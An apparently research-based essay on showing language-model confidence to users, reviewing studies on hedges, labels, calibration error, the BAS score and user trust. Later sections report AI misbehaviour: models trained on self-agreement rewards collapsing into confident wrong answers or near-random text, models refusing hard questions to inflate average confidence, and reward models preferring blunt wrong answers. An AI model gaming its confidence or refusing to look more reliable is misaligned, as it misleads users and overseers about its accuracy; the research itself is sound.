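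"85% confident" is even more ambiguous because it doesn't name an event. A display could specify what was counted and for which kind of question, as in "In tests on questions about drug doses, 85 of every 100 answers with this mark were right." If the score instead came from asking the model the same question repeatedly and measuring agreement, an honest display would read "The model gave this dose in 85 of 100 attempts." A patient could reasonably take the first statement as a reason not to check the dose, but not the second, because a model that had learned a wrong dose could repeat it just as often.

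Interviewees asked for explanations of this kind, and *When Should I Trust This?* recommends them. The experiment included a "Learn more" link beneath the labels, but participants saw a screenshot and could not open the link. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would read a fuller explanation or act differently after reading it.

### "I'm not sure, but"

The clearest evidence that expressed doubt can improve decisions is now old. In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions for *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). Three groups saw replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, presented as a fictional search engine. The replies were right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For two of these groups, half the replies began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in impersonal form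 ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The fourth group had no AI, and everyone could search the web.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Used own web search | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% | 3.36 |
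| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% | – |

First-person hedges reduced users' agreement with the system and improved their accuracy by about nine percentage points. They also made people less willing to use the system, even though people's beliefs about its competence and honesty hardly changed. A company that chose its wording by users' willingness to use the system again would have picked impersonal hedges, which had a smaller and not statistically significant effect on accuracy.

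People without AI did slightly better than any group that had it. Almost all of them searched for the answer, while most people with AI did not. On questions the AI answered correctly, people's accuracy rose from 77.9% without AI to 88.5% with unhedged replies. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 64.7% to 33.0%. First-person hedges recovered only part of that loss.

Kim and colleagues placed these hedges at random, so the hedges were no more informative than the labels in the screenshot experiment. They helped by making people more careful in general, which is useful when half the answers are wrong. The experiment doesn't show that people can use a hedge to tell good answers from bad ones, though informative hedges might work better than random ones.

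Participants' explanations of the hedges suggest why the wording might matter. Over half of those who saw hedges thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly, perhaps because it found conflicting information. People in the first-person group were more likely than those in the impersonal group to blame the system's limitations (21% versus 7%), while the impersonal group was more likely to blame the sources or the difficulty of the question. A few participants suspected that the hedge was there to avoid liability or make the system seem thoughtful. If users come to see every hedge as legal boilerplate, they have little reason to check a hedged answer more carefully than any other.

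### Marks on words and reasoning steps

Villavicencio and colleagues adapted this design to test more detailed displays. Their 192 participants, nearly all with degrees and none in medical jobs, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with replies from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the other groups saw either words shaded red, a diagram of reasoning steps with a score on each, or a single bar for the whole reply. People could open links in the reply or search the web in a panel beside it.

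| Display | Same answer as the AI | Said they relied on the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 67.5% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Marks on words | 73.0% | 63.5% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Scores on steps | 66.9% | 74.3% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| One score for the reply | 65.7% | 64.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

Marking uncertain words made people significantly more likely to agree with the model's answers. It did not significantly widen the gap between their agreement with right answers and with wrong ones, which would have made the increase useful. The researchers think the marks reassured readers about particular parts of a reply. When only a few words are red, readers may take the rest as confirmed. Some participants said the shading showed them where to look, while others called it visual noise.

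People who saw scores on the steps opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display, and made fewer web searches. They apparently used the diagram in place of outside sources. One said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information". The display made the model's argument easier to inspect, but a model can present a clear argument for a false claim.

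People generally liked this display and the single bar. Both displays made people less confident in their own answers, which could be a good thing, since they were right only about two-thirds of the time. No display significantly improved accuracy, but the researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small improvement.

The comparison also can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the scoring method and the visual form changed with it. The word marks came from token probabilities and had an adjustable threshold, while the other scores were self-reports. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level of detail calls for its own method. But a better-calibrated word score, or a plain list of steps, might have had a different effect. The experiment tested displays that a company could build cheaply.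 It is weaker evidence about how a good signal would affect people, because the scores were often too high even on wrong answers.

Its participants were also more sceptical at the outset than those of Kim and colleagues. Without any display, they agreed with the AI 67% of the time, compared with 81% in the earlier experiment. The samples and replies differed, so this is weak evidence of a change in public attitudes. But many participants said they already checked AI answers because earlier ones had been wrong, which leaves less for a display to achieve.

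### Numbers, labels, phrases and highlights

No experiment described here compares how well people make decisions with each of the four formats. The screenshot study compared numbers, labels and phrases, but it measured only impressions, and the differences were too small to determine which design to use. The other evidence comes from separate studies with different tasks.

Numbers are precise, and software can compare them with a threshold. *When Should I Trust This?* reports that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), working before chatbots were common, found that showing a system's confidence improved trust calibration, meaning how well people's trust matched the system's reliability. Kim and colleagues cite later work in which numerical confidence improved performance at classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions. Such systems choose from a short list of answers, so it is obvious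 which event their numbers refer to.

In a 2024 study by Kapoor and colleagues, 181 participants took a multiple-choice exam with suggestions from Mistral 7B, a small open model, and a confidence score beside each suggestion. When the scores came from a version trained on graded answers, participants accepted confident suggestions more often than doubtful ones. When the scores were random, participants mostly ignored them. When the model without that training was asked to rate its own answers, its scores were too similar to offer much guidance.

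This is better evidence for the value of an informative signal than the experiments with random hedges. It also suggests that people can learn to disregard a useless one, perhaps because an exam, unlike a single screenshot, lets them compare scores with what they know over many questions. But the scores mainly helped the weakest participants and did less for average accuracy. The researchers called the study preliminary, and the comparison they plotted had only 20 people per version.

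Labels such as "high" and "low" are quicker to read, and interviewees thought them sufficient for simple questions. The labels don't show the threshold, though. A patient can't tell whether "high confidence" begins at 70% or 95%, and the company may have chosen the cut-off for questions with lower stakes, such as those about recipes.

Phrases such as "probably" or "very confident" fit naturally into a chatbot's reply and can specify what is in doubt, but people disagree about how much confidence these phrases express. This problem is worse when a product works in several languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people some of the hardest geography questions on a trivia site, along with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". They asked whether participants would rely on the answer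 or look it up. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

The models partly follow the conventions of each language. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to include an expression of certainty or doubt in its answers, 59% of those expressions in Japanese were weak, while 80% of those in Mandarin were strong. Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese users were also more likely to disregard hedges, which cancelled the benefit of the extra hedging. A developer who tested a phrase in English and then translated it would therefore not know how cautious the translation made readers.

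Earlier research found that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers that claim certainty. Readers may therefore take an unmarked answer, such as "100 mg twice a day", as a sign of high confidence. A chatbot that hedges only its doubtful answers is showing two levels of confidence, whether or not its designers intended it to.

Highlights can show which part of a long reply is doubtful, but the designer must choose what they represent. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2025), Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted pieces of AI-written code that programmers would probably need to edit. *When Should I Trust This?* reports that programmers finished faster with these highlights and preferred them. Highlighting tokens with a low generation probability is not enough, because a low probability may reflect only that the same variable could have had another name. The likelihood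 of an edit is closer to what the programmer needs to know.

Other highlighting studies reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* had mixed results. In one, colouring phrases by factuality made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another, marking uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

Even an accurate highlight leaves the reader to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long AI-written texts and mark whatever seemed uncertain. The marks ranged from single words to whole passages, and some concerned the relation between two sentences. One reader noticed that a text dated an object's first observation to 1054 and later dated its first detection to 1968. Neither sentence would necessarily receive a low confidence score by itself.

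The U-Lens system groups doubtful material into items to inspect and ranks them by priority. For each item, it gives information for judging the problem and options for responding. Eighteen people checked long answers using U-Lens and a version that showed only confidence cues, and they could verify only a limited amount. With U-Lens they checked more efficiently, chose better targets and reported a lower workload. The study supports adding guidance to a confidence display, but it was small, and it compared only these two displays, so it doesn't show that either is better than showing nothing.

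### When a signal leads to better reliance

The experiments support the fourth premise of the case for displaying confidence only under certain conditions. People react at least a little to signs of doubt, but they also react to meaningless signs. Whether the reaction helps therefore depends on how often the signs appear on wrong answers and how many answers are wrong.

The figures from Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of the requirement. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. These results are exploratory, and the overall difference between hedged and unhedged replies was not significant. If they held generally, and the chatbot hedged a share $h_R$ of its right answers and $h_W$ of its wrong ones, the hedges would add correct decisions when

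$$8.4\,(1-q)\,h_W > 3.0\,q\,h_R$$

Hedging at random, so that $h_W = h_R$, passes this test only if the chatbot is right less than about 74% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 50% of the time, so random hedging could help. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, its hedging rate on wrong answers must be at least 3.2 times its rate on right ones. A chatbot that hedged 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones would pass. The AUROC of its hedges would be about 0.73, which is within the range researchers have found for factual questions.

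Even so, the gain would be about one extra correct decision per thousand questions. The same hedges would add about 23 if the chatbot were right half the time. The impersonal wording led to a larger loss of correct decisions when the AI was right, so at 90% accuracy it would do more harm than good. Confidence displays will thus tend to help less as models become more accurate.

This calculation may be too pessimistic. Participants saw hedges on half the replies, regardless of whether the replies were correct, and would have had good reason to pay more attention to hedges that were rare and reliable. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, although taking a wrong dose is usually worse than needlessly checking a right one. A display could therefore be worthwhile even if it slightly lowered the share of correct decisions.

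A signal also helps only if people can act on it. Participants in the hedge experiment could search the web, and those who did so without AI had the best results. The step scores made people check less, because the display seemed to offer enough evidence by itself. A warning beside the labetalol dose should therefore lead directly to the label text or a pharmacist. Designers should also count how often people follow it, since approval ratings would not have revealed the drop in link-clicking.

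The premise is most plausible when the confidence signal has proved informative on the kind of question the user is asking, the user is told what the figure refers to, and there is a quick way to check the answer. Existing experiments test these conditions separately, mostly with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions that the researchers supplied. The premise is still only a reasonable hypothesis for people asking about their own prescriptions.

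## What a wrong confidence display costs

A confidence display can make answers look more or less likely to be right than they are. It can also be uninformative, showing the same figure, such as 75%, beside every answer. Or it can be accurate on average but overconfident about one topic and underconfident about another. The harm a wrong display does depends partly on what users would have done without it.

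### What wrong labels cost

In the earlier example, half of 100 answers are 90% likely to be right and half are 60% likely. If the costs are multiplied by 20, accepting a wrong answer costs 100 and checking one costs 20, so it is still worth checking any answer that is less than 80% likely to be right. The total cost is 1,500 for a user with accurate labels and 2,000 for one who knows only the 75% average and therefore checks everything.

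Now suppose a display marks the weaker half 85%. Both labels are above 80%, so the user checks nothing, accepts all 25 errors and pays 2,500. This user would have been better off without the display.

Without a display, a more trusting user checks nothing and pays 2,500. The inflated label adds nothing to that cost, and a label that is too low saves the user money by prompting checks.

| Label on stronger half / weaker half | Answers checked | Errors accepted | Cost | Change for a user who would have checked everything | Change for a user who would have checked nothing |
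|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% (accurate) | 50 | 5 | 1,500 | −500 | −1,000 |
| 90% / 85% (overconfident) | 0 | 25 | 2,500 | +500 | 0 |
| 70% / 60% (underconfident) | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | −500 |
| 75% / 75% (uninformative) | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | −500 |
| 60% / 90% (reversed) | 50 | 20 | 3,000 | +1,000 | +500 |

The trusting user may be the more realistic one. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw unhedged AI replies did their own web search only 19% of the time. But the table is based on the assumption that both users act on the labels, and someone who never checks the AI's replies may ignore the labels too.

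Calibration error is a poor guide to these costs because a wrong label does damage when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the user's threshold. Labels of 99% and 79% have an ECE of 0.14, yet the user makes the same choices as with accurate labels and pays 1,500. With labels of 90% and 81%, the ECE is lower, at about 0.11, but the user checks nothing and pays 2,500.

When a display is wrong about only one topic, it harms the people who ask about that topic. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions about doses, every answer had a 90% label, but only 45 of the 100 answers about rare drugs were right. At the costs used here, nobody would check the answers, and the 55 errors about rare drugs would cost 5,500. If answers about rare drugs had a separate 45% label, users would check them, at a total cost of 2,000. The cost to people asking about common drugs would be the same either way.

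Real models' calibration varies widely between topics. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve models, all now fairly old, to state their confidence in their answers. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 3.5% on multiple-choice medical questions and 70.5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

### Whether people notice

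In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people looked at photos of New York, Chicago and San Francisco and named the city. Without help, they got 65.1% of the photos right. For each photo, participants made a first choice, saw an AI's choice and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time for every participant, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten practice photos and a survey, each person judged 30 more photos without learning which answers were right.

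In a second experiment, another 126 people received help during the practice. They read a description of the AI as underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, learned after each photo whether their final answer was right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end.

| Average confidence shown | Help during practice | Recognised the miscalibration | Switched to the AI's choice | Gain over first choices (percentage points) |
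|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 28.6% | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | – | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 26.2% | 69.6% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 76.2% | 44.9% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | – | 58.8% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 73.8% | 46.1% | 8.0 |

Without help, most people thought the wrong confidence figures were about right. They took more wrong advice when the displayed confidence was too high and rejected more good advice when it was too low. An error of ten points in either direction removed roughly 40 to 45% of the benefit of having the AI.

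Even so, every group improved on its first choices. No group saw the AI's choices without a percentage, so the experiments can't show whether a wrong display is worse than none. The experiments also tested only the average level of confidence. The percentages for individual photos varied by up to 15 points around that average, and "well calibrated" meant only that the average matched the AI's accuracy.

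Telling people about the problem helped them recognise it but did not significantly improve their results. People warned about overconfidence accepted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more good advice. They trusted the AI's choices less, although its accuracy had not changed.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The warning also gave the direction of the error but not its size, so even a careful reader couldn't work out the right figure. A company that knows its answers marked 80% are right 70% of the time should display 70%, because a warning leaves each user to guess the correction.

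People's self-confidence tends to follow the AI's, so wrong figures can also distort how they judge themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that this worsens self-judgment among people who are already overconfident but less confident than the AI. An inflated display would put more people in this group. Training people to judge themselves better may not solve the problem. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that such training made people less likely to reject good advice, but no less likely to accept bad advice.

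### Learning to correct a biased figure

People can learn to correct for a biased display if they see the outcome every time. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch moving dots and judge whether an AI had correctly named the more common colour. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each judgement, participants learned whether they were right. Over 50 trials, their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten to 86% in the last ten with standard confidence figures, from 55% to 87% with overconfident ones, and from 62% to 88% with underconfident ones.

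Li and Steyvers modelled how a person converts the AI's stated confidence $c$ into a personal estimate $v$ that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, the person adjusts both in proportion to the surprise, $g - v$. The estimated starting averages were $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, though people varied widely. Someone with these values reads a stated 50% as about 65%, and a stated 20% as about 41%. New users may therefore trust the AI too much when its stated confidence is low, which is when they should check its answers.

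Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. When higher figures meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy reached only 69%. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of this group as non-learners because they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. In the other groups, fewer than 15% failed to learn.

These were generous conditions. The figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time, far more often than real confidence scores for factual questions allow. Participants also got feedback 50 times in about nine minutes, far more than chatbot users usually get.

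### Trust after confident errors

When people do see the outcomes, a few confident errors can make them cautious for a long time. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 invented questions with answers and confidence figures from a simulated AI. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the outcome. One group saw reasonable confidence figures throughout. Another saw ten reasonable figures, then five wrong answers in a row with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more reasonable figures.

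After the errors, this second group bet about 5 cents a question, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw no such errors. They also judged the AI's answers correctly less often, 78% of the time compared with 89%.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of errors. One confident error had no clear effect on bets. Five reduced participants' later winnings from 207 to 158 cents, and nine reduced them to 118. People's judgement of the answers gradually recovered. In the group that saw five errors, 86% of judgements were correct up to the 40th question and 90% after it, close to the 92% among people who saw no errors. But their bets stayed low, at about 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

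The distrust also spread to other topics. Confident errors about mathematics reduced bets on trivia questions, and vice versa, though the effect was larger on the topic with the errors. A chatbot that is badly overconfident about rare drugs could therefore lose users' trust in its accurate figures for common ones.

Some of this caution was reasonable, because five confident errors in a row are good evidence against a system. But it put users at a disadvantage, because the later figures were reliable again. The game took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show how trust changes over weeks of ordinary use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes this as still poorly understood for language models, because most studies use set tasks.

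More recent experiments with actual language models suggest that users may not become cautious at all if they don't learn whether the answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful chatbots 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful chatbots persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%. Reliance was high in the early conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

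The results from Jones and colleagues qualify the earlier finding from screenshots that trust falls more after an error marked as high-confidence. Trust falls only if users discover the error. If they rarely do, as with many medical questions, a company could show inflated confidence for a long time without losing their trust. However, Jones and colleagues didn't show any confidence figures, and five conversations are too few to study how trust recovers.

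### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

Wu and colleagues designed the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) to measure how useful confidence figures are for deciding whether to accept an answer. They imagine users with different confidence thresholds $t$ and apply the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests of language models. Accepting a right answer gains 1, accepting a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, and declining to use the answer scores 0.

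In the cost example above, the threshold is 0.8. Compared with checking, accepting a right answer saves 20 and accepting a wrong one loses 80. The loss is four times the saving, which matches the odds at that threshold, $0.8/0.2 = 4$.

A user accepts the answer if its stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$. BAS averages the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. If the answer is right, every user with a threshold up to $s$ gains 1, so the score is $s$. If it is wrong, the score is

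$$\int_0^s -\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score is therefore $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$. This is highest when $s = p$, so stating the true probability scores best, as with the Brier score. But BAS penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, stating 75% scores 0.40 on average, stating 55% scores 0.35 and stating 95% scores 0.20.

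A model that always stated zero confidence would score 0, because nobody would use its answers. All twelve models scored above zero on the medical questions but below zero on SimpleQA, where scores ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. By this measure, users would have done better to ignore the SimpleQA answers than to act on the stated confidence.

Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA, 68.1% and 68.8%, but their BAS scores were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama had given more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

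When Wu and colleagues used graded answers to correct GPT-4o-mini's confidence figures on SimpleQA, its ECE fell from 88.6% to 3.6% and its BAS rose from −3.86 to 0.001. The correction mostly made the figures harmless. Only about 9% of the model's answers were right, so with an accurate display, nearly all users would see that they shouldn't rely on them.

The score has weaknesses as a guide to displays. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out that a single wrong answer with near-certain confidence can dominate it. A wrong answer marked 99.99% scores −8.2 and one marked 99% scores −3.6, although few users would treat the two labels differently. The score also weights all thresholds equally, which assumes that a tenth of the imagined users consider a wrong answer at least nine times as bad as a right one is good. Wu and colleagues allow other weightings for particular uses.

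BAS also assumes that someone applies the threshold, and a company can't simply leave this to the model. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering almost every question even when the penalties for errors were high enough that declining was the better choice.

### Whether to err towards low confidence

If a company can't make its confidence figures accurate, understating them may seem safer. Wu and colleagues argue that underconfidence is often preferable to confident errors, and their score reflects this. In the betting game, right answers with low confidence damaged trust less than wrong answers with high confidence. In the cost example, low labels save money for users who would otherwise check nothing.

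The experiments support this advice less if we judge by results. In the betting game, people later earned about 4.2 cents a question after seeing underconfident answers and 4.0 after seeing overconfident ones, compared with 5.2 after seeing neither. With the city photos, too, confidence figures that were too low did about as much harm as those that were too high.

But both experiments treated every mistake as equally bad. When a mistake is serious enough, a user should check every answer whatever its label, so low labels do no harm. An honest instruction to check would work just as well as a false percentage, though.

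People may stop noticing warnings that appear constantly. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reports that most quantitative studies of security and privacy notices have found that users dismiss them too often. Some attribute this to habituation, in which people respond less to notices they see frequently. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings for users of ChatGPT and Claude, recommends limiting redundant ones for this reason. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) suggests showing disclaimers only when error rates are particularly high. Most of this reasoning comes from other kinds of warning, and longer studies would be needed to establish how quickly people tire of low-confidence marks in chatbots.

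A warning may make some people more confident in what an AI tells them. One of the 52 people surveyed in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Even when a warning lowers trust, it doesn't necessarily help people choose what to check. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that warnings about health risks reduced trust in language models but did not significantly change how confident people felt about deciding when to use them (an average of 3.85 out of 5 with warnings and 3.97 without).

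The cost example shows roughly how much habituation matters. Suppose a user who would otherwise check nothing follows a share $r$ of the low marks they see, chosen at random. If every answer has a low mark, the total cost is $2{,}500 - 500r$. If only the weaker half does, it is $2{,}500 - 1{,}000r$. The total is therefore 2,000 whether the user follows accurate labels half the time or constant warnings every time. If people pay less attention to constant warnings, the advantage of accurate labels is even larger.

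A cautious company can keep its confidence estimate accurate and add separate advice instead of deliberately lowering the figure. For example, it could tell users, "Answers like this were right 90% of the time in our tests. Check the dose on the leaflet before taking it."

A low figure is easier to justify when the company has too little evidence for a precise one. If 18 out of 20 graded answers about a group of drugs were right, the measured accuracy is 90%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 90 right out of 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%. A display could show the lower end of the interval, labeled as such, and the company could raise that figure by grading more answers.

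## Objections that apply even to an accurate display

Suppose a company has solved the problems described so far. Its chatbot marks the labetalol dose "60%", about 60% of answers with that mark are right, and the patient knows what the figure means. Critics could still object that the display shifts blame to the patient, tempts developers to inflate the score or drives customers away. They could also say it might expose the model's workings, cost too much to run or appear beside answers that can't be right or wrong.

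### Who answers for a mistake

Even an accurate confidence display can help a company shift blame to its users. If a patient takes a wrong dose that the chatbot had marked 60%, the company can reply that it warned them. This seems unfair because the patient controls only whether to check the dose, while the company can improve the model, decline certain questions or put the leaflet text on the screen. Similarly, a pharmacist who says "I'm about 60% sure of this dose" and hands over the tablets has been candid but hasn't done the job.

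However, users can be blamed even when they see no confidence score. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) describe the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers cited judicial authorities that an AI system had made up. The court sanctioned the lawyers, who had no confidence score to warn them. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, so the case is a poor guide to how courts would treat a patient. A recorded score can also count against the company. If its logs show that it gave thousands of people a dose with a confidence score of 60% and no link to the leaflet, it can't claim that it didn't know the dose was uncertain.

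A company also can't assume that a warned user has checked the answer. Biswas and Lin collected 489,283 exchanges from two sets of real chatbot conversations and classified what the user wrote next. When the chatbot had made a checkable claim, users asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The ratio of requests for support to plain acceptance was only 1.10 times as high after hedged answers as after other answers. Some users may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it, but this is weak evidence for treating a hedge as shifting responsibility to the user.

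The objection therefore applies to a company that thinks showing the score fulfills its duty. Liability rules should determine how far a warning excuses the company. But the objection is not a reason to hide the score, because hiding it would make the patient no safer.

### When the score becomes a target

If customers prefer the chatbot that shows 90% confidence more often, its developer has a reason to raise the displayed confidence, and could train the model to do so directly, whether or not the answers improve. Researchers have already rewarded models for being sure or for agreeing with themselves, though for a different purpose, which was to train them on problems without known answers.

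He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when training rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. If that answer currently has a share $p$ of attempts, the share that best satisfies the reward is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Whether the answer is right doesn't enter the formula. Suppose a model gives the wrong starting dose, 200 mg twice a day, in 60% of attempts, and that $\beta$ is 1. One full round raises the share to 80%, a second to 92% and a third to 97%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. A display based on sampling agreement would then show 97% beside the wrong dose.

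He and colleagues trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding agreement worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Then agreement kept rising while accuracy on other problems fell. The most stable settings they found delayed this collapse only until about 1,000 training steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy made the model repeat itself. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the rest, it became more confident in its original answer.

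Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw a more extreme result. Their model ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same answer, almost regardless of the question, because this maximises agreement. They could keep the early gains by stopping training in time, but they needed a small set of graded problems to know when to stop.

Gentler methods help to some extent. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that directly maximising a model's certainty led to collapse, but that training stayed stable when certainty was used only to weight some answers against others. He et al. later saw certainty rewards degrade too, though slowly. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that a fixed bonus for rare answers prevents collapse if developers add it at one point in a common training algorithm, but not if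 they add it one step later.

The best reply is to reward accurate confidence instead of high confidence, using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. This removes the incentive to inflate, but a model can still avoid any penalty by giving a useless answer with a stated confidence of zero, while an honest "50%" on an even chance brings an average penalty of 0.25. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, warn that a model trained for accuracy first and confidence afterwards may start refusing or evading questions. They train both together with separate rewards, as Ma, Wen and colleagues did. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone reduced its expected calibration error on factual questions from 0.66 to 0.14.

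Calibration rewards can also fail without any strategic behavior by the model. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports some runs in which a small model's stated confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its training accuracy improved.

Pressure from sales is easier to contain if someone outside the company enforces calibration. The average of a calibrated score equals the share of right answers, so the company can raise it honestly only by making the model right more often. But the company could also raise it by having the model refuse hard questions. In the earlier example of 100 answers, half marked 90% and half 60%, refusing the weaker half would lift the average score from 75% to 90% without improving any answer. An auditor should therefore count refusals and use graded questions that the developer hasn't trained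 the model on.

None of these experiments involved a display or paying customers, so they don't show that a company would behave this way, but they do show that a signal can stop tracking correctness once training rewards it. Because of this objection, a company that uses any such display has to measure the score's accuracy again after each round of training.

### Whether users want to hear doubt

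A company that admits doubt may lose customers to one that doesn't. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of this pressure in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, on 284 exam questions with 49 different prompts, most of which included an instruction to express certainty or doubt. The models' replies expressed certainty 20% of the time and doubt 14% of the time, and 47% of the replies that expressed certainty were wrong.

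Zhou and colleagues traced this tendency to training on human ratings. Models without that training hedged more often than they claimed certainty, and models with it did the opposite. They also tested a public reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and steers training towards them. Its average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers that claimed certainty and −1.86 for hedged answers. In the ratings used to train it, hedges were slightly more common in the texts people rejected (5.02%) than in those they chose (4.47%), and so were claims of certainty. The raters disliked hedges but didn't prefer claims of certainty, which favours the flat tone that chatbots use.

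Newer reward models share the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top model in a public ranking. All five preferred a blunt wrong answer to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the hedge came before the right answer, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers reduced the bias without retraining the models, by finding the direction in the activations that separates hedged answers from blunt ones and subtracting it. The corrected models preferred blunt answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they had ranked wrongly.

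For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated an AI's replies to 18 questions in February 2026. They were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers less accurate than the right ones. Refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when two of the 18 replies were refusals, but made no significant difference when four were. Refusals also didn't lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate. A company that chose between models by satisfaction with each reply would therefore prefer one that guesses to one that refuses.

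A hedged answer still gives people something to use, and they seem to tolerate it better. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, impersonal hedges did not reduce people's willingness to use the AI. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment with science news in which disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect, and suggests that people who want firm answers would rather not hear about uncertainty.

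Companies also have a commercial reason to admit doubt, because false assurance can make a reliable signal less useful later. Zhou and colleagues had groups of 25 people play 50 rounds of a quiz about obscure capital cities, deciding each time whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers, people made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers early on. In later rounds, when the wording was reliable again, this group made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had seen five hedges on correct answers.

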